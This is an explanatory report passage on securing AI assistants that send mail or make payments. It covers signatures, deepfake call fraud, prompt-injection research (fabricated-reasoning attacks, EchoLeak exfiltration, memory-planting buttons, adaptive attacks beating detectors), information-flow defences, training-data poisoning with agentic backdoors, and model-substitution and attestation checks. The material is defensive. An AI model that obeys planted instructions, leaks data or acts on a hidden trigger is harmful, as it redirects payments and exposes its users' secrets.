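The chain can be valid even when total spending exceeds Anna's limit. The purchasing agent might authorize two helpers to spend up to 300 euros each, and both could spend the full amount. The supplier has to keep a running total for Anna's grant and refuse any order that would take it past 500 euros. If her grant covered several suppliers, no single supplier could see the total, so a bank or another shared service would have to track it.

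Nothing in this chain restricts which account receives the money. If someone changes 4417 to 9902 in the supplier's payment details, every signature in the chain still verifies. Anna could prevent this by including the supplier's account number in her grant, provided she got it from a reliable source. The chain also can't show whether planted text led an authorised agent to place the order.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published in September 2025, uses signed mandates for a similar purpose. In its first version, a shopper who is present signs a cart mandate for particular goods at a particular price, while one who will be absent signs an intent mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price. The bank or card network receives a payment mandate showing that an agent took part. Google named more than 60 supporting organisations at launch, which suggests interest but doesn't measure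 how many payments use the protocol.

### When an assistant writes and a person signs

Long before AI, people signed letters that others had drafted. A signature usually means that the signer accepts the text, whether or not they wrote it. It is weaker evidence of acceptance when an email program signs everything an AI assistant sends, because the person may never have seen the message.

A firm can start by giving the assistant its own address and DKIM key. DKIM lets a domain publish several keys under different labels, and Crocker and colleagues mention keys for individual users or for partners who sign on the domain's behalf. If someone misuses the assistant, the firm can revoke that key without affecting its employees' mail. Recipients may not notice which key signed an email, so a separate key mainly helps investigators.

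For payments, the firm should also record a person's approval separately. Suppose the clerk's screen shows 4417 because an AI summary is wrong, while the payment request contains 9902. If the clerk signs only the request, the clerk will appear to have approved 9902. The approval record should therefore include the clerk's identity, the time, a digest of the request, and a copy of what the screen showed. An investigator could then tell whether the clerk overlooked 9902, saw a misleading summary, or approved 4417 before someone changed it.

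A separate record of approval can't show that the clerk read the screen carefully. Someone who approves 200 requests a day will probably start clicking without looking. It makes sense to require approval for new payees, changed account numbers and large sums, and to let the assistant send routine replies under its own name.

### Live voice and video calls

A fraudster can support a false invoice with a phone call in a cloned voice. In its full report for 2025, the FBI attributes about 1% of losses from business email compromise, or $30.3 million, to schemes involving AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The real share may be higher, because victims can't always tell that a voice or an email was synthetic.

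The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in a case that Hong Kong police made public in February 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message that claimed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a confidential transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

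Police believed that the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add voices. An unexpected question might have exposed such a recording, but it is a poor defence against software that alters a face and voice live. An ordinary call also carries no signature that ties the voice to a person. A meeting service can authenticate an account, but a thief may have taken over the account.

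A clerk who calls back on a known number doesn't have to judge whether the caller's voice is real. The clerk ends the call and dials a number the firm recorded before the request arrived. The number must not come from the email, the caller or the AI assistant, since an attacker could have supplied it through any of them. The clerk should then ask the supplier to read out its account number instead of asking "Is it 9902?", because a busy person may just say yes. A thief who has also taken over the supplier's phone line could still answer, so for a large payment the clerk should call a second person at the supplier on a different number.

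## Keeping planted text from steering the model

An email that passes every signature check can still contain a prompt injection, which is text that redirects the firm's assistant by exploiting how language models process input. For instance, the text might be in a document that the supplier's employee forwarded from somebody else.

Because a model reads instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, developers add markers that assign each part a role, such as the user's request, the model's own reasoning or a tool's result. They train models to give the operator's instructions the most authority and to use tool results as information without obeying them. But the model learns this ranking only from examples, so it can still follow an instruction in an email as if the user had written it.

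Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify roles mainly by style. They trained probes, which are classifiers, to estimate from a model's internal activity which role it was assigning to each token. They trained the probes on the same web text enclosed in each role's markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then tested a probe on a conversation about gardening. It gave the model's reasoning an average probability of having the reasoning role of 85% with correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the markers assigned the whole conversation to the user.

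An attacker can therefore gain authority by imitating the right style. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. On all but one of the models, the command alone worked at most 2% of the time. When the researchers added fabricated reasoning in the model's own style, it worked 56% to 70% of the time. In a related test, rewording such reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument cut success from 61% to 10%. The attacks targeted OpenAI models up to GPT-5, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

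### How planted text arrives

Planted text can arrive through web pages as well as email, and if a site allows comments, strangers can plant text there without the owner's involvement. An assistant that searches a shared folder before answering will add whatever it finds to its prompt, so a planted document can stay there until someone asks a question that brings it up in the search.

Tool descriptions are a less obvious place to plant text. The harness puts a description of each available tool into the prompt to indicate when the model should call it. Whoever writes or updates a tool can hide an instruction in its description, and the model will receive that instruction even if it never calls the tool.

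An injection can last beyond one session if an assistant saves the planted sentence to memory as a fact or a preference. Later sessions will then include the sentence without the email or web page it came from.

### EchoLeak and the "Summarize with AI" buttons

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email, files and chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how an outsider with no account could extract data by sending one crafted email, which nobody had to click. The email got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and its filter for links. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) identifies a familiar pattern in which planted text makes an assistant find private data and write it into a web address. A request for that address then delivers the data to the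 attacker's server.

This kind of attack leaves behind the email, unless someone deletes it, and an outgoing web address that contains the stolen data. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that there is no evidence that anyone used it maliciously, so investigators have no known theft to trace.

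In the second case, ordinary businesses tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. Many of the links were in "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites. Clicking such a button opens the reader's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request to summarize the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts and does not say how many memories changed, but it says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

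These attempts leave better evidence than most injections. The link contains the whole request in readable form, mail and click logs record who received and opened it, and the user's list of saved memories may show the result. Microsoft also traced the practice to public tools, including CiteMET, a software package that generates the buttons.

Microsoft published searches that security teams can run for links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source". The searches cover at most the past 30 days, so a firm that questions a purchase made months after the click may have only the memory entry as evidence. The link names the company that benefits, which is good evidence against that company if the link was behind a button on its own website. The evidence is weaker if the link came in a stranger's email, because a rival could have sent it.

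### Marking, training and detectors

Developers often test defences against a fixed set of known attacks, but a real attacker can try a text, revise it based on the result and try again. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to obtain forbidden answers. The researchers automated the trial and error with search programs and reinforcement learning, and also held a competition with more than 500 participants.

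Marking untrusted text is the simplest defence. Microsoft uses a version called spotlighting to isolate untrusted input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Another version, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an attack adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful planted text presented the attacker's goal as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so reminding the model of that task didn't help.

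Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source or to resist known attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time on the AgentDojo benchmark, but the adaptive attack raised that rate to 96%. Many successful attacks on trained models imitated the operator's instructions, as one would expect from the work of Ye and colleagues.

A detector is a separate program that checks text before the model acts on it. The adaptive attack beat three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Planted text can look like a routine office policy, so a detector strict enough to catch it will also flag honest messages.

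MELON, another of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the model makes the same tool call again, something it read probably caused the call. The adaptive attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON and 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous conditions, including ample computing power and, when the target was a detector, its confidence score after each attempt. A thief who emails one firm wouldn't see that score, but could buy the same product and practice on it. The researchers still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

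### What developers report in 2026

Newer models resist planted text much better, but the figures depend heavily on the test. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 8,648 of 272,000 attempts against 13 models succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. But The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark of especially strong attacks, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts.

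An attack's chance of success depends on the kind of task as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

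Prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15, according to Anthropic's system card, quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The rates within 15 attempts were 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks and covers coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios in a separate test of browser agents.

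OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to attacks planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. That cuts successful attacks from about 38 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. However, OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train the model and to test it, so the result may be weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

A low success rate matters less to an attacker who can send many emails. If a planted instruction worked 0.2% of the time, sending it to 10,000 firms would hijack about 20 assistants. A firm that lets its assistant make payments therefore also needs a control that works even when the model has followed a planted instruction.

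### Carrying labels through the computation

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, can help guard against planted text. Software labels each piece of data with its origin, carries the label along as the data moves, and checks it before any risky action. The check does not depend on whether the model recognises the attack.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes CaMeL, which applies this idea to a plan written as a program. A model turns the user's request into code in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes how the system labels inputs by source and checks a policy when the program calls a tool.

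To pay the supplier, the program might find the email, extract the amount and account number, and request the payment. Hidden text in the email cannot add a step that sends the vendor list to a stranger, because the model wrote the program before the email was opened. The text can still change the extracted account number, so the policy has to check where that number came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, because Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

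FIDES, a design from Microsoft researchers, lets the model choose each step but controls what the model reads. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its two kinds of label. An integrity label says whether data is trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. If Anna and Ben may read one file, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both. A summary of a trusted file and an untrusted one is untrusted.

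A model's output gets the combined label of everything the model has read, since nobody can reliably tell which parts influenced the output. Under this rule alone, reading one outside email would make all of the assistant's later decisions untrusted, and a strict policy would block every payment. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in variables and showing the main model, the planner, only their names. If the text needs interpreting, the planner can pass the variable to an isolated second model that has no tools.

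### The altered invoice in FIDES

Suppose the supplier's invoice gives the account ending in 4417, but hidden text in the file says to use 9902. With FIDES, the payment would go through these steps:

1. The clerk asks the assistant to pay today's invoice from the supplier. FIDES labels the request trusted.
2. The assistant opens the email. FIDES labels the body and attachment untrusted and stores them in variables, so the planner never reads the hidden text.
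3. The planner asks the isolated model for the amount and account number. The isolated model follows the hidden text and returns 9902. FIDES stores the answer in a new variable, which is also untrusted.
4. The planner requests a payment of 18,400 euros and gives that variable as the account. FIDES fills in 9902 and keeps its label.
5. Before the payment tool runs, FIDES checks the policy. The decision to pay came from the clerk's trusted request, but the account number is untrusted, so a policy that requires trusted values blocks the payment.

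This policy would also block an honest invoice, because the account number, 4417, would come from an untrusted email too. The firm could instead require only the account number to come from a trusted source and let the amount come from the invoice, perhaps up to a limit. The assistant would then take 4417 from the firm's vendor list and ignore the number in the email. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar rule for messages, where only the recipient, not the text, must be trusted.

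Costa and colleagues tested looser policies that did not check the values passed to tools. These policies would stop planted text from starting a payment nobody had asked for, but would let the value 9902 through at step 5.

Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what an email says, such as whether it contains an invoice. FIDES can restrict the isolated model to answering yes or no and show that answer to the planner. An attacker may be able to turn a no into a yes, but can't use that answer to send the planner an instruction. Costa and colleagues didn't test this feature because few of the benchmark's tasks needed it.

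### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with the model GPT-4o. An ordinary agent fell for 152 attacks, while FIDES with its policies fell for none. Both counts leave out cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. The protection reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
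|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes on average 8% more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of policies. But a firm that has no such policies today would lose almost half of the banking tasks by switching from an unprotected agent to FIDES. A stronger model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% with a weaker model.

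Some of the lost tasks are ones the policy is meant to block. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES can't distinguish this from an attack, because in both cases the contents of an untrusted file determine what happens to the money.

These tests used a fixed attack, and none of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was an information-flow design. There is still good reason to expect labels to resist adaptive attacks better than those defences did, because rewording planted text does not change its label. An adaptive attacker would have to find data with the wrong label or a harmful action that the policy permits.

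Wrong labels are a realistic problem. If the firm labelled every email that passes DMARC as trusted, it would also trust an invoice sent from the supplier's hijacked mailbox. Costa and colleagues mention relabelling a document as trusted after a detector has cleared it, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantees. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trusted, so an instruction hidden in one would reach the planner directly.

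Permitted actions can also leak data. The researchers who found EchoLeak argued that an outside email should not be able to reach privileged data, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Confidentiality labels are meant to enforce this, but FIDES by default checks only tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless. It could therefore miss a reply containing a link with private data in its address. Costa and colleagues say the system can check replies too, and an operator should require this if the user's screen loads links or images automatically.

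### What labels add to the evidence

An ordinary log may show that the assistant read six documents and then requested a payment to 9902, without showing which document supplied the number. Labels can identify the document. FIDES names each variable after the tool and field it came from, so a record of the blocked payment could trace 9902 to the isolated model's answer, and that answer to the attachment to a particular email. An investigator would know which email to preserve and where to look for the hidden text. If the policy had allowed the payment, the same record would connect the completed transfer to the attachment.

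To provide this evidence, the harness has to save the labels and the links between variables. From a label of only "untrusted", an investigator could tell why FIDES blocked the payment but could not identify the email. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have written the data, which would be more useful. But these lists grow quickly. If the planner reads ten emails directly, its next decision is labeled with all ten senders, and the investigator still has to find out which passage caused it, for example by rerunning the assistant and removing one passage at a time.

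When an action is blocked, the record shows only that an untrusted value reached a place where the policy required a trusted one. This does not prove an attack, because a legitimate invoice can trigger the same rule.

### Text that needs no forbidden action

A label records where text came from, not whether it is true. If a dishonest employee changes the supplier's account to 9902 in the vendor list, FIDES will treat the number as trusted and allow the payment.

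Planted text can also do harm without causing an action that a policy forbids. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one email contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. FIDES would send the empty summary, because its policy allows messages to contain untrusted text. A stricter policy could prevent this, but would also stop the assistant from sending accurate summaries of outside email. The researchers did not treat attacks that only altered text as successes, so their count of zero successful attacks excludes them.

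In an example from Microsoft, a finance director clicks a "Summarize with AI" button that plants a memory in an assistant. Weeks later, the director asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. It recommends the company that planted the memory, and the director signs a contract worth millions. A rule about payments or outgoing data would not stop this, because the assistant is supposed to recommend a provider.

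The same could happen with the supplier's invoice. A thief writes that the supplier has changed banks, the assistant repeats this in its summary, and the clerk enters the new account number, 9902, in the vendor list. From then on the number is trusted because an employee entered it. The assistant could label the claim as coming from an outside email, but the clerk would still have to phone the supplier to check it.

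## Checking that the right model produced the answer

A firm may choose a model for its purchasing assistant because the model resists planted text well. The firm loses that protection if a different model answers the assistant's requests, or if someone has altered the chosen one.

A developer trains a model on a large body of text to produce its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. A provider loads the weights onto its servers. Serving software then combines each request with a system prompt (standing instructions) and generates the reply, which may pass through a relay on its way to the firm.

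| Step | What someone can change | What may reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Plant documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour | Very little, unless the tester knows what triggers the behaviour |
| Weights | Replace the files, or compress them to save money | Signed files, statistical tests |
| System prompt | Add or rewrite instructions | Unexplained input tokens on the bill |
| Serving software | Send some requests to a cheaper model | Statistical tests, remote attestation, proofs of inference |
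| Reply in transit | Rewrite an account number or a command | A relay that runs attested software, or the provider's copy of the reply |

In an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Sharif argues that existing tools protect these steps separately. According to the draft, no production system signs each reply in a way that ties it to a model version and its training data.

### Signing the model's files

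Model signing applies ordinary digital signatures to a model's files. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version of a tool for this in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, on behalf of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

Suppose a developer releases a model as ten files. The tool hashes each file, lists every file's path and hash, and signs the list. The developer can sign with its own private key or use Sigstore, a set of tools and services for signing software. With Sigstore, the developer logs in through an identity provider, and the signature is tied to that identity. This spares developers from managing long-lived keys (Google, 2025). Sigstore also records each signing in a public log, so a developer can notice signatures it never made.

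A user who downloads the model tells the tool which identity should have signed it and which identity provider should have confirmed that identity. The tool checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the hashes with the signed list. If someone has changed even one weight, the hash of the file containing it will not match.

Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, is still labelled "alpha". Signing also helps only people who have the model's files, which customers of Claude or ChatGPT never receive. A provider could verify a signed model and then serve them a different one.

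### Poisoned data under a valid signature

Google notes that its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Poisoned training data can cause harm even without a break-in, because the developer collects the harmful documents itself, usually from the public web.

Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model wrote normally until it met the trigger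 and then produced gibberish, a kind of hidden behaviour that researchers call a backdoor.

The attack failed with 100 documents and worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

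Gibberish output does little damage, and developers train models further before releasing them. When Souly and colleagues planted a different backdoor and then continued training on clean data, the backdoor's success rate slowly fell.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever it encountered a file path containing the word "anthropic". A victim who worked with such files would supply this trigger, so the attacker would not have to plant it. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a note about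 a software update.

The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so for only 10.5%. The poisoned data totaled about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in the 250 documents of the earlier study. Some attacks still succeeded on the largest model with about 500,000 poisoned tokens, but a reliable backdoor of this kind probably takes far more than 250 documents.

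Ordinary testing did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

If a developer signed such a model, every check would pass, because the developer would have hashed the files after the poisoning. The signature would correctly show that the firm had the developer's model. If an investigator later found the backdoor, the signature would also show that it was already in the released files and that no host had added it.

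### Testing for a substituted model

Someone who can reach a model only through an API can check the model by comparing its replies with those of a copy known to be genuine. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) makes this comparison a statistical test, with the null hypothesis that the API and the genuine model give the same probability to every possible reply to the test prompts.

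In the main version, the auditor takes 25 short passages from Wikipedia and asks for continuations of up to 50 tokens. The auditor collects about 250 replies from each source, an average of 10 per prompt, then takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. Leaving out a scaling factor, the test calculates:

D = (average matches between two genuine replies) + (average matches between two API replies) − 2 × (average matches between a genuine reply and an API reply)

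If all three averages are 20, D is 0. If replies from the same source share 20 tokens on average but a genuine reply and an API reply share only 14, D is 12. To test whether a D of 12 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of at least 12, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

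A test's power is its chance of flagging an API that actually differs. Gao and colleagues report a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked models. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test always told apart models from different families, but it told apart the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

They then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. A flag doesn't establish fraud, since compression or a wrongly implemented setting would also change the replies. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, and states that the company did not see the work before its public release.

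A dishonest provider has several ways to evade such tests. One is to send only some requests to a compressed model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when a provider did this with 20% of requests, the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) fell to about 5%, the same rate at which it flags honest providers by mistake. With smaller models, the power stayed below 20% even when the compressed model answered every request, which is much lower than the median power that Gao and colleagues reported.

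Mixing helps a provider less than this suggests. A provider that substitutes 20% of replies gives up most of the savings. D grows with the square of the substituted share, so it shrinks to about a twenty-fifth of its value for full substitution. An auditor would then need roughly 25 times as many replies, raising the price of a $1 audit to about $25.

A provider can cheat more effectively by recognising the audit. If its software spots a well-known benchmark question, it can send that request to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Auditors can respond by using prompts that look like their ordinary work, such as invoices. Providers can also withhold log probabilities, the model's figures for how likely each token was. Cai and colleagues consider these the strongest evidence available from software alone. Asking the model for its name is nearly useless, because a system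 prompt can tell it to give a false one. Text watermarks wouldn't prove which model answered either, since a provider could use the same mark on several models.

### What relays did in 2026

Two studies in 2026 applied such comparisons to companies that resell access to other providers' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and examined three of the resellers closely. Eleven of 24 endpoints (combinations of reseller and model) failed a test that compares a model's style of answering with the styles of known models. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers.

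Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model is evidence of substitution but does not prove it, and that lower accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause. Even so, a reader of one of those 187 papers could not be sure which model produced the results.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 for *What the Middleman Delivers*. They flagged unusual answers from 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few relays, this difference could still be due to chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag, so a single audit is weak evidence of what a relay will deliver a month later.

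The researchers also looked for changes unrelated to the choice of model. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request had turned tools off, which could be serious for an assistant that carries out whatever calls it receives. None did so in the second round. A firm can guard against this by having its own software block any call the request did not permit.

Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. A relay could produce this surplus by inserting a hidden system prompt or by overstating the token count, and an outside observer couldn't tell which. Even 4,200 tokens is enough for several pages of instructions. The researchers could see the account balance at only one of the relays with a surplus, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

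Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious insertion in 3,332 replies. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding of 9 malicious routers among 428, because at that rate a sample of 20 would contain an average of 0.4 malicious routers. A malicious relay may also act only in response to a particular tool or keyword, or after a certain number of requests, so a fixed set of harmless test prompts could miss it.

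### Remote attestation, step by step

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software is running on a distant machine. It relies on an enclave, a part of the machine that the operating system cannot read or modify. Nvidia has extended this protection to its Hopper and Blackwell chips, so a provider can run a whole language model inside an enclave.

Suppose the firm wants to send an invoice to an open model on such a service:

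1. The provider publishes its serving software, which accepts only weights with a stated hash.
2. The firm, or an auditor it trusts, builds the software from the published source and calculates its measurement, a hash of everything the enclave should load.
3. The provider's machine loads the software, and the hardware measures what it actually loaded.
4. The firm's software sends a nonce.
5. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement, the nonce and the enclave's public key. The graphics chip supplies evidence about itself in a similar way.
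6. The firm's software checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurement matches the expected one.
7. Only then does it send the invoice, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

The nonce again guards against replay, and the enclave's key prevents the provider from having one machine attested and answering from another.

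The protection has a fairly small effect on speed. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at a time, the enclave reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or about 3%. With a single request, the reduction was about 15%.

Attestation identifies software but doesn't show that it is harmless. A poisoned model would still have the expected hash. A provider that supplies the system prompt after the enclave has started can also change the prompt without changing the measurement. With a closed model, the firm could confirm only that the weights match a hash the provider chose.

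A relay can use attestation too. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes AEGIS, which puts only the 851 lines of code that carry requests and replies inside an enclave. The relay's operator still handles accounts and billing but sees encrypted text and token counts. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of router attack in the researchers' tests and added about 6 milliseconds per request. The model provider doesn't have to change anything, but the relay's operator has to install AEGIS. A dishonest operator will do so only if customers refuse to use relays without it.

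### TEE.fail and the chip makers' response

All of this depends on the keys inside the chips staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts some of those keys. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing between them. Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption for this data, so the same data written to the same memory location always has the same encrypted form. The attacker can use the repeated patterns to work out secret keys.

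The equipment for the attack costs less than $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work estimated around $170,000. The attack works on servers with DDR5, the current generation of memory. Two attacks published weeks earlier, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted the older DDR4.

The stolen keys include those that sign attestations. The researchers used them to run work on Nvidia chips without any protection while still passing Nvidia's attestation. In the example above, step 6 would succeed, the firm would send its invoice, and the provider could read the invoice or answer with any model.

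The attack requires physical access to the server, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix, and both companies treat physical attacks as outside what these products are meant to withstand. That position is reasonable for a customer worried about network intruders or other tenants of the same cloud. It is much less reassuring when the suspect owns the servers, as a small reseller might. The firm would do better to choose a service whose hardware sits in another company's guarded data centre, though it would then have to trust the data centre's staff.

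### Proving which model computed a reply

Verifiable inference lets a provider produce evidence about each reply without special hardware. The simplest method is for a checker to repeat the request with the same weights and compare the two replies, but these often differ even when the provider used the right model. This happens because a server processes many requests together, and the number in each batch slightly affects the rounding. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size alone changed between 0.32% and 0.59% of tokens on small Llama models. At those rates, a 200-token reply has a 47% to 69% chance of containing at least one changed token, after which the text can diverge completely.

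*TOPLOC* (2025) checks which model produced an answer by hashing the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while writing. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which, unlike ordinary hashing, gives similar inputs similar hashes, so small rounding differences don't cause a mismatch but a different model does. The hashes take up less than a thousandth of the space of the activations. In the published tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms.

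Checking a reply is faster than generating it because the checker already has the whole reply and can process all its tokens at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on strangers' computers, reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original generation. The project's checkers can also sample replies at random. If a provider cheats on 5% of its replies, checking 100 of them will catch it 99.4% of the time, as long as the provider must submit its hashes before it learns which replies will be checked.

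*DiFR* (2025) describes a variant in which the provider and the checker share the random seed used to pick tokens. The checker can then compare the tokens themselves, without a record of activations. Both methods require the checker to have the weights, so customers of a closed model would depend on an auditor whom the provider had given access.

A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash, and then proves mathematically that a reply came from those weights, without revealing them. The customer doesn't have to trust the hardware or repeat the calculation, but the provider has to do much more computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. A proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds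 to check.

The same paper proposes a protocol that needs less computation. The provider commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only the values and weights along one path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, and a single check could miss cheating elsewhere in the network. A provider of a closed model may also object to revealing even a few weights at a time.

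The largest model in these results for zero-knowledge proofs of inference has 7 billion parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reaches 13 billion, taking 131 seconds to generate a proof for a 512-token test and less than half a second to check it, but it proves how a developer trained a model. A wait of several minutes might be acceptable before an 18,400-euro payment, but not in a conversation. If the model did write 9902, a valid proof would show only that the number came from the model, not which document or training example led to it.

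## Keeping logs that cannot be rewritten unnoticed

To find out where 9902 came from, the firm needs a record of what the assistant read and did, even if it can prove which model answered. Hash chains, Merkle trees and outside witnesses can reveal later edits to that record, but they can't show whether an entry was true when the harness wrote it. For that reason, the firm needs a second record from a separate program.

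### What to record

For an assistant that sends messages or requests payments, the log should contain:

- the exact model version, its settings, and the provider or relay that returned the answer
- the full input, including the system prompt, with the source of each part (such as an email's identifier or the author of a memory entry)
- the model's raw output, and the final message as sent
- every tool call with its arguments and result, including calls that the harness refused
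- each approval, with the clerk's identity and a copy of what the screen showed
- the time of each event and the version of the harness

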